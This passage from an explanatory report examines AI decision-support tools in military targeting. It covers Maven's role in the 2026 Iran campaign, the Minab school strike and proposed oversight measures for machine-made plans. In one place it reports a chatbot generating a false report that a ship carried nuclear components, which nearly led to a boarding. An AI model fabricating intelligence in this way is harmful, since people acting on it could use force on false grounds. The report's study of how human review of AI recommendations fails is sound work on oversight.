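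If the better tool is also much faster, far more people could come to harm, even though each recommendation is more reliable. At Shereshevsky's hundred targets a year, there would be ten mistakes a year if ten in every hundred targets are bad and get through, as with the weaker tool. At fifty targets a day, or 18,250 a year, there would be 365 mistakes a year, or one a day, if two in every hundred are bad and get through, as with the better tool.

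Counting errors equally can also mislead. Developers will usually fix the obvious flaws first, such as choosing a weapon that can't see through cloud. The three bad options left in a hundred may look the most convincing, and they may also be the most harmful.

Reviewers also reject good options. Suppose they reject one good option in ten. With the weaker tool, they stop 20 bad options and lose 7 good ones, while with the better tool they stop 1 bad option and lose about 10 good ones. Reviewing the better tool's options is worthwhile only if approving a bad option does more harm than losing about ten good ones. That could easily be true of strikes near civilians but may not be of a routine supply run.

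A reviewer's skill may also decline over the years. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgement by making decisions under uncertainty, and that relying on software takes away this practice. They rely mainly on the writings of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, rather than measurements of officers who have used such tools for years. But their argument fits the assumption in the example above. An officer who sees random options in sets of three will find a bad one in only about one set in eleven from the better tool, compared with two sets in three from the weaker tool.

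### What would be a fair comparison?

People who plan without software also make mistakes. In DASH-3, evaluators judged only about half of the human planners' options viable, although the planners were working outside their training. Commanders can also miss flaws in a staff's plan. The cadets changed their answers about as readily for a human analyst as for an AI, and the Israeli personnel approved more strikes on human advice. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to trust advisers.

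A fair test compares the quality of the plans that commanders finally approve with and without the software. It would be unfair to compare the software's plans with a perfect staff's, its raw output with a staff's finished plan, or an expert tool with people who have never done the task.

A fair experiment would give experienced commanders the same missions, information and deadline. Some would review plans from a trained staff, and others would review plans from software. Researchers would plant equally serious flaws in both sets, including omissions, and count the flawed plans that commanders approved and the sound ones they rejected. They would also weigh the harm each mistake would cause, since ten small scheduling errors may matter less than one unlawful strike. A third group, in which the software's first choice went ahead without review, would show whether human review improved the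 results. It might not, since Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

An experiment to measure how often reviewers catch bad options would have to be large if the software produced few of them. Researchers would need perhaps 50 bad options to measure the catch rate with any confidence, and if 3 per cent of options were bad, reviewers would have to read nearly 1,700 to see that many. Researchers could save time by planting more flaws, but reviewers who often find errors will start to look for them, which would make their catch rate higher than in real use.

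## What has happened when commanders used such systems in war?

The largest known use of such software in combat began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officers used Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets and plan strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the school strike, so much of the public evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

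### How Maven puts a strike together

The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a much broader system that now collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems to see all this.

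Once an officer has a target, the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it. It then generates courses of action, each with a direction of attack and munitions. The officer clicks on one to choose it and can start the strike from the same screen.

Maven influences what to attack as well as how. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, the software suggested targets during the planning for Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This goes further than the CSBA proposal, in which the commander chose the tasks.

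American procedure requires people to vet and approve every target, whether or not software suggested it. Someone nominates the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. A former senior defence official told the Post that the commander is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Formally, Maven is therefore a decision support system with a human in the loop.

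Accounts of the role of language models are less consistent. Klare reports that Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a strike as damage reports came in. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists.

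This disagreement may be partly about wording, since a model that sorts and summarises records can determine which ones an officer reads first without adding any to the list. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over permitted uses and brought in OpenAI and others, so the model inside Maven has probably changed.

In Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy was under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These widely circulated figures are old and measure how well software recognises things in images, so they are a poor guide to the quality of a target list that people compiled largely from existing records.

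### Who else uses such systems?

In August 2026, NATO announced that its version of Maven had reached full operational capability. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that this followed extensive testing across the alliance's operational command, and that about 550 people used the system in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The announcement shows that NATO considers the system ready, but does not measure how good the plans are. Five people familiar with the matter told the Post that Israel's armed forces also use Maven. Palantir declined to comment.

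The Israeli military wrote in November 2023 that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", was helping it produce targets in Gaza quickly. The more serious claims are about a second system, Lavender, and come from six unnamed intelligence officers. They told the magazine +972 in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. The officers' similar accounts are substantial evidence of how some units worked, but they can't establish how often the reviews failed.

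There is less public evidence from other countries. The British Army has described ASGARD, a network that links sensors, software and weapons, and tried it in an exercise in Estonia in 2025. Ukrainian forces have used software throughout their war with Russia, including GIS Arta, a program that matches a reported target to a gun able to hit it. This matching is similar to the auction in the CSBA wargames, but the problem is much smaller. Ukrainian developers are more doubtful about software that finds targets. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Public evidence from China is mainly research, such as the Zhengzhou University study of air attacks, which shows what engineers are working on but not what commanders use.

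### The campaign against Iran

American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to the Post, and 11,000 by the end of the month, according to Democracy Now! (2026). On 8 April, the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total was roughly three times that average, or one target every 86 seconds.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, which is running the war, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data and could cut work from hours or days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true, but they don't establish how long a person spent on each target or what that person examined.

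The United States and Israel had prepared their target lists beforehand, so the number of strikes on the first day doesn't show that reviewers had only 86 seconds for each target. The Israeli military spoke of "thousands of hours" spent identifying sites, and the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades. But people familiar with the planning told the Post that hundreds of locations were added to the list in the last few weeks before the strikes, and that older targets may not have been vetted again.

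The campaign has not brought the victory that its speed suggested. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, nearly nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning.

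Feldstein criticizes the choice of objective more than the software. The United States also failed to get decisive results from heavy bombing in earlier wars fought without such software, so the outcome in Iran is weak evidence about Maven.

### The building in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school occupied a two-storey building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The most detailed early account of the strike is a New York Times story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Times found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The Post dated the dividing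 wall to 2015. The rest of the base, on the same block, stayed in military use.

Information about the school was publicly available. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

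American target records still listed it as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

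In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

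### The checks that failed

According to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data. Those officers are responsible for checking the data they receive. When a record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The inquiry had not yet established why nobody caught the outdated data.

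Albergotti's sources say that people normally check such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for this. The Decoder adds that the formal process for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional, and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for this one.

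CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats the finding and quotes two sources who said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings to re-verify old intelligence were repeated.

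The military had also cut the staff responsible for considering civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years, partly by using teams that advised on a target's civilian surroundings. By the time of the war, according to Torpey, such teams across the Pentagon had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no specialist from any of the teams looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

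A rough calculation suggests how much this mattered. If comparing a target's record with a recent image and a public map takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Thirteen people could do that in a normal working week, and one person would need about three months. Complicated targets would take longer, but a building with a sports field and its own website should have been among the easier ones to check.

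### The strike and the dead

On the morning of 28 February, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, the school was phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons were seven and eight, told the Post he was standing outside the entrance when the first missile struck, and that two more blasts followed within about ten seconds. Both boys died. A local media organisation with ties to the government was present at the interview, but a video that the Post verified supports his account of several explosions.

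A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council later concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school. In July, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction carried by 95.5 WSB, still listed the number of munitions as unknown. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. This finding fits the account of a wrong database entry, since the missiles seem to have gone where officers sent them.

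Counts of the dead differ. The conflict research group Airwars made the most careful one, spending months matching names to public evidence. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group confirmed the names of 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents who each lost at least one child. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's count.

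| | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Post reported in March | at least 175 | many |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as AP reported in September | 168 | most |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |

Cohen's breakdown of 168 children and 14 adults can't be right if Airwars has correctly identified 34 adults. It may come from a report that mistook the total for the number of children. The UN figures match the Airwars list exactly and may draw on it, so they may not be an independent count. The best-supported range is 157 to 168 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

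### An inquiry without a published result

By 11 March, the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted the report in April, but Central Command kept it. An American official told Cohen that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

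The military also left out the last of the three stages in which it normally assesses the damage from a strike. In the first two, analysts check whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and they finished these within a week. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that leaving it out was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command also restricted access to its interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped officers who were still planning strikes.

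President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a bill limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November.

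### Did the software contribute?

In March, investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake. Officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error in wartime.

Earlier mistakes give them some support. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. The error was almost the same as the one in Minab, but Maven was not involved. Lawfare lists later American mistakes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians.

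Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error. People failed to notice changes in satellite images and missed public information that an internet search would have turned up, and software is good at both tasks. Palantir's actions after the strike give this argument some support. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the company added features to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these had already caught some anomalies. If so, a similar check might have identified the school, but Maven apparently lacked one at the time of the strike.

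Critics are more concerned with how fast software can worsen an error than with who made it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned in Klare's article that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on the machine. Feldstein argued that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations.

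In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg an account that partly supports the critics. Someone entered the Minab site, still labelled as an IRGC facility, into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is unclear why they thought it would. The officials listed this over-reliance among three failures, with bad intelligence and old satellite imagery.

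The March and September accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label on the building for years before Maven handled it, and the software then seems to have carried that label into a list of recommendations that some users trusted too much. The mistake began as a human error, but that doesn't explain why it wasn't caught. The September account deserves some caution because its sources are anonymous and some of them may benefit from blaming over-reliance on a supplier's product. Palantir, which also has an interest, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

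The argument about shrinking time applies less to this strike, because a school doesn't move and the military had about seven years after the analyst's note to correct the entry. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmations. But the administration chose that pace because it wanted an overwhelming first day, and commanders could have postponed any target whose record was old.

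Speed may also have affected which targets were struck. Staffs that need hours for work Maven does in minutes can prepare fewer strikes, so they start with the most important targets. Without Maven, a naval compound in Minab might have been struck later or not at all. The DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may help explain why the record was so poor. If software lets a force attack further down its list, the force will strike more targets whose records nobody has maintained. This is speculation in Minab's case, because Trump had made the Iranian navy a priority and the site could have been on any first-day list.

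Several facts that would help settle the matter are still not public:

- Who approved the school as a target, and how long did that person spend on it?
- Did Maven's screen show the age of the record, or the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed?
- Why did Maven recommend the site for the first day, and would it have been on the list without the software?
- Did Claude process any document about the site? Amnesty reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets.
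- Did anybody open a recent satellite image before the strike?

### What the approver could see

Amodei also said that "a human made that final call, not Claude". David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed this too. They are probably right, since American procedure requires a human decision and no account has suggested that Maven launched the missiles by itself. But human approval did not protect the children, because the record the reviewers had apparently identified the building as a military facility.

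A false entry of this kind is much harder to catch than a flaw in the plan. The recommended weapon can suit the building, the coordinates can be exact and the unit can be within range. A lawyer who asks whether a naval facility is a lawful target will correctly answer yes. These checks compare the plan with the record, so they don't reveal whether the record is wrong about what is at the site.

Adding reviewers may not help much either. If three reviewers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a bad target, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if they all rely on the same wrong entry and nobody checks other sources, they will all miss it every time. The planners in 1999 had the same problem because they relied on the CIA's identification of the site.

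So approval by a person does not correct an error that the person cannot see. But in Minab, some of the error was probably visible. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that many records were badly out of date, even if they didn't know that a school was missing from this one. The Decoder cites a Times report that the satellite images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. Commercial images already showed the playground in 2018, so a careful look at even the old images might have been enough to catch the error.

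Software can also introduce the false fact. Torpey describes an episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that produced a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The U.S. military came close to boarding the ship. An officer asked to approve the boarding would have been in much the same position as the officer who approved the strike on Minab, reviewing a sensible plan based on a claim that someone else should have checked.

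Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He put more weight on whether anyone checks the result afterwards than on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, he said, so suppliers don't build them.

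## What would adequate oversight of a proposed plan require?

Oversight of a machine-made plan is adequate if the person reviewing it, with the information and time available, could have recognised a bad plan and stopped it. This test is stricter than asking whether a person approved the plan. Oversight can fail this test for months without causing harm if the software happens to produce good plans.

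For oversight to be adequate, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the plan and have the rejection take effect, and enough understanding of the plan and the facts behind it to know when to reject it. In Minab, the officer who approved the strike presumably had the authority to refuse it but did not know the building was a school. The analyst who noticed changes there in 2019 knew more but apparently couldn't take the building off the list.

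The usual terms for human oversight mostly concern the authority to decide. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for "meaningful human control" instead of "human in the loop", while accepting that the latter is appealingly simple. That standard comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend it to decision support systems because time pressure and opaque software can sideline the person who formally decides. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closest to defining comprehension. Its test is whether operators have enough time and awareness of the system's limits to compare machine-made courses of action critically. An operator could pass that test and still have no workable alternative to the software's plans.

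### Twelve aircraft and ten minutes

Suppose a missile craters the runway at an air base called North at dusk, while its twelve fighters are in the air with 45 minutes of fuel. The farther of the two other military bases, West, is 30 minutes away. Sending the orders and landing the aircraft one by one takes another five minutes, so the commander has ten minutes to decide where to send them.

The software offers three plans. Plan A sends all twelve fighters to the nearer base, East. Plan B sends six to East and six to West. Plan C sends eight to East and four to a civil airport. Each fighter needs 10,000 pounds of fuel to fly again at dawn. The enemy has a 20 per cent chance of closing each military base overnight, independently of the other. On the software's data, A and B compare as follows.

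| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fighters ready at dawn | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Chance that at least six are ready | 80% | 96% |
| Chance that all twelve are ready | 80% | 64% |

Software that maximises the average number of fighters ready rates the two plans equally. B is better if the commander needs six fighters to protect a convoy, and A is better if the morning's task needs all twelve.

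The data also overstate East's fuel. They show 150 thousand pounds, but transport aircraft took 70 thousand yesterday and nobody updated the record. The remaining 80 thousand pounds will refuel only eight fighters, so Plan A can't get all twelve ready and its average falls to 6.4. Plan B is unaffected because it needs only 60 thousand pounds at East.

### Before anyone uses the software

Someone has to choose between "at least six" and "all twelve" before the missile lands, and it should be the commander rather than a programmer. Few commanders can judge an objective function by reading it, but they can judge it by its results if the staff run it on a dozen past or invented cases and show which plans it ranks first.

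Tests should include bad data as well as good, because a tool can score very well on clean data and still recommend a plan based on an outdated fuel record. Early systems often avoid difficult conditions. *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes an experimental planning program that handled only known targets and did not deal with night operations or weather. That was reasonable for a first demonstration, but it doesn't show how the program would perform in the dark or in fog. Tests should also cover the crew, for example by giving them a wrong fuel figure in a rehearsal to see whether anyone notices.

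American procurement rules don't guarantee such a test. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary AI targeting programme through the Pentagon's pathway for buying software. Guidance on responsible AI is extensive, but the pathway requires no oversight plan. It also doesn't require a check, before the programme leaves its planning phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. Much therefore depends on the individual programme manager. A mandatory check could become more paperwork unless passing it required evidence that real users had caught planted errors.

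Probasco, Toner and colleagues, in *AI for Military Decision Making*, want commanders to understand what these systems can and can't do before relying on them. They recommend training, officers responsible for the use of AI, and records of incidents. But Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, point out that checking a tool takes some of the time the tool saves, which tempts a busy force to stop checking.

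Some choices also need a more senior person. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements should remain human.

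Plan C raises a similar question, because using the civil airport could be lawful but still endanger passengers and anger the host country. Nobody can settle that with the host government in ten minutes. Unless the commander has permission in advance, with a clear rule about who may use that permission, the software should leave out plan C and tell the commander why.

Allies may disagree about when to permit an action. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has made its members' machines work together without settling whose limits apply when two members share a system. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold for permitting an action, in machine-readable form, before the allies field the system. This would expose disagreements early, but the allies would still need a way to resolve them. Applying the strictest threshold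 is simple, but it lets the most cautious member slow down everyone else.

### With the plan on the screen

If a display reads "150 thousand pounds, reported 36 hours ago by East's fuel officer", the commander can see that the figure is old and knows whom to phone to check it. A display that reads only "fuel at East: sufficient" gives the commander no reason to doubt plan A. The software could also show that plan A needs 120 thousand pounds, so the commander knows there is enough fuel unless the record is too high by more than 30 thousand pounds.

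Reviewers can't check every input, so they need to know which ones could change the decision. The 20 per cent risk to each base is a guess, but it doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because at any risk between 0 and 100 per cent, B gives a better chance of having at least six fighters ready, and A gives a better chance of having all twelve if the fuel is there. The assumption that the risks are independent matters much more. If one attack would close both bases, B's chance of having six ready falls from 96 to 80 per cent and its advantage disappears. A commander with ten minutes should therefore ask about the fuel and a combined attack rather than debate the 20 per cent.

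The screen should also show the best discarded plan that takes a different approach, and explain why the software discarded it. A tanker might have kept six of the fighters in the air while engineers repaired the runway, but the software may have ruled this out because it treated the tanker schedule as fixed. A commander can change that schedule, but only if they know it was the reason the plan was ruled out.

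A commander must be able to reject the software's plans in practice. Players in the CSBA wargames could not write their own plans. But JAPCC reports that in Kalkar Sky, a 2022 exercise, the air commander received plans from both the experimental program and human planners, who had the same data, and could choose the best. Commanders need human planners to have that choice. NATO Allied Command Transformation expects a project called Next Generation Targeting to shrink staffs while letting them track and validate more targets. If a staff becomes too small to plan without the software, its commander can still formally reject a plan but has no alternative.

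At North, even a large staff couldn't write a good new plan in ten minutes. The commander needs a fallback that the pilots already know, such as a list of which airfield each flight goes to if its own closes. The fallback should also take effect if the commander doesn't answer, because under an ordinary human-in-the-loop rule the twelve aircraft would circle until they ran out of fuel.

A minimum review time can protect reviewers from pressure to approve plans without examining them. At a panel described in TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*, one speaker argued that militaries must deliberately slow down decisions at some point. Another, Herwin Meerveld, replied in effect that the fast, unpredictable environment creates the demand for AI, so one side can't choose a slower war. The minimum should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm waiting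 would do. A planned strike on a building can usually wait an hour, but fighter jets low on fuel can't.

Such a minimum also limits how many plans a force can approve. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one reviewer working without a break can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift. The opening campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, which would take eight such shifts to review. A force with fewer reviewers would have to submit fewer targets or accept shorter reviews. A timer also can't ensure that reviewers examine the plan, since they may spend the time on something else.

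For the fighters from North, a well-prepared staff could divide the ten minutes like this.

| Minutes | Check | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirm that the runway is closed and how much fuel each fighter has | The software is solving the wrong problem |
| 1–4 | Phone East and West at the same time about runways, parking and fuel | East is short of fuel |
| 4–6 | Read how the plans differ and which assumptions they share | All the plans depend on East |
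| 6–8 | Rerun the software with the correct fuel, then with East closed | The ranking changes |
| 8–9 | Have one officer argue against the leading plan | The plan doesn't serve the commander's intent |
| 9–10 | Decide and send the orders | |

The phone call finds the missing fuel. It fits into three minutes only because the staff know which figure matters, have the number, and can call both bases at once. The rest of the work has to happen earlier:

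- The commander decides how many fighters the morning's task needs, and whether to limit the number at any one base.
- The host country agrees to the use of the civil airport, or refuses.
- Engineers check which bases can service these fighters, and test the software with missing and outdated records.
- Pilots learn the fallback plan, and the staff rehearse the ten minutes with errors planted in the data.

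### While the plan is running

A plan that was good at minute ten may be bad at minute twenty, so the commander should approve it together with conditions that will bring it back for a new decision. Plan B might come back if either base closes, if East reports less than 60 thousand pounds of fuel, or if a fighter has too little fuel to reach its assigned base. Each condition corresponds to an assumption that made the plan acceptable.

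The software should watch for these conditions and alert the commander, because relying on a person to notice them is risky. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, argues that a person supervising an active system will almost certainly be unable to pause, question and stop it the way Stanislav Petrov did with the false missile warning in 1983. People also lose concentration when little happens. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests testing systems at different paces in simulations before an operation to find a pace that keeps people engaged.

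Too many conditions for returning a plan to the commander can produce too many false alarms. If a plan has six conditions and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about one plan in four will return without good reason (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26 per cent). Commanders who get that many false alarms will probably start dismissing them. It's better to use a few conditions tied to serious harm.

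Each condition also needs an instruction for when the commander can't be reached. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would think through possible situations in advance and authorise a response to each. For the fighters, the directive might be "if East closes, go to West, but don't use the civil airport". This gives the commander time to deliberate, but it works only for situations that somebody foresaw.

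### After the decision

A useful log records both what the database contained and what the screen showed. If East's record included a date that the display left out, the designers need to fix the display. If the date was on the screen, the staff may need more training or time. The log should also record the discarded plans, any changes the commander made, and how long the review took. Without these details, investigators could not tell whether the commander had a fair chance to catch the mistake.

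Reviewers' rejection rates are easy to collect, but changes in the rate are more informative than its level. If reviewers reject 5 per cent of plans early in a shift and none in the last two hours, and the plans are similar, fatigue is a likely explanation.

Planting errors in plans directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of baggage to see whether screeners spot them. A military staff could plant flawed plans among routine ones, such as tanker schedules, as long as the software stops any that reviewers approve before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. That is precise enough to identify a serious problem, but not to show a small improvement. Planting errors during a real emergency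 would be reckless because it would take time from the real decision.

An auditor from outside both the command and the supplier should examine the records and compare them with evidence from other sources. Annett and Giordano warn that a force may judge the results of its actions through the same data systems that shaped its decisions. If the software counts a fighter as ready once it lands at East, the records will show plan A as a complete success even though the four fighters there have no fuel. An auditor could discover the error by asking the squadron how many took off at dawn.

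### Tested measures and proposals

Few of these measures have strong evidence behind them, and some of the evidence comes from simpler tasks than reviewing a whole plan.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Changing the orders and rerunning the software | Players used it in the CSBA wargames, which had no planted errors |
| Offering human and machine plans together | Tried in the Kalkar Sky exercise |
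| Giving reviewers more detail | Tested on Israeli personnel; it affected approvals, but its effect on catching bad recommendations is unclear |
| Telling reviewers how well tested a source is | Tested on West Point cadets, who gave tested sources more weight |
| Automatic checks of a plan's timing and resources | Tested in simulation in the Zhengzhou study |
| Flagging inconsistencies in target intelligence | Palantir reportedly added this after Minab, and it caught some anomalies |
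| Planted errors | Airports use them routinely; for military plans, a proposal |
| Minimum review times, return conditions and advance control directives | Proposals |

The proposals are not necessarily weaker than the measures people have tried. Showing the age of a record takes little effort and is hard to object to, even without an experiment. A minimum review time needs more evidence because it clearly delays decisions and may achieve nothing.

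### Where should human decisions go?

Designers disagree about where in the process people should have input. In the simplest design, a person gives one approval at the end. For the fighters, reading three plans and choosing one would take perhaps two minutes. This final approval protects against a machine acting entirely by itself and identifies who made the decision. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, credits it with legal clarity and control over escalation when a decision commits a force.

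Annett and Giordano object in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time a commander is asked for final approval. Approval can also become a habit, so that nobody uses the veto. A good display would reduce both problems, because a commander who can see the age of the fuel record can still reject plan A at the last step.

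Approving a plan in stages lets people catch mistakes before later steps build on them. The commander might approve the description of the problem, then the data, then the shortlist and finally the plan. At three minutes each, four approvals take twelve minutes, two more than the commander has. Annett and Giordano object that approving every step gives up the speed that makes AI attractive. Reviewers may also pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows.

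A less obvious drawback of repeated involvement is that it makes flaws harder to trace. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes arrangements by how much the person interacts with the AI, from monitoring alone to a continuing exchange, and finds an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. A commander who changes the task order five times has had a real part in the final plan, but investigators will find it harder to work out whether a flaw came from the commander or the software. That difficulty seems acceptable when the exchange improves the plan.

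Annett and Giordano propose Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, which builds the commander's intent into the software beforehand. They represent the software's activity as a spectrum, A(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that rarely change, such as the purpose of the mission, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to the mission and the acceptable risk. The behaviour that people allow is S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). An audio equaliser works similarly when it turns down the treble and leaves the bass alone.

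This adds almost no delay during the ten minutes, because people did the work beforehand. It also covers the intermediate choices that nobody has time to approve. If the commander has set a limit of eight fighters at any one base, the software never proposes plan A, whatever the fuel record shows.

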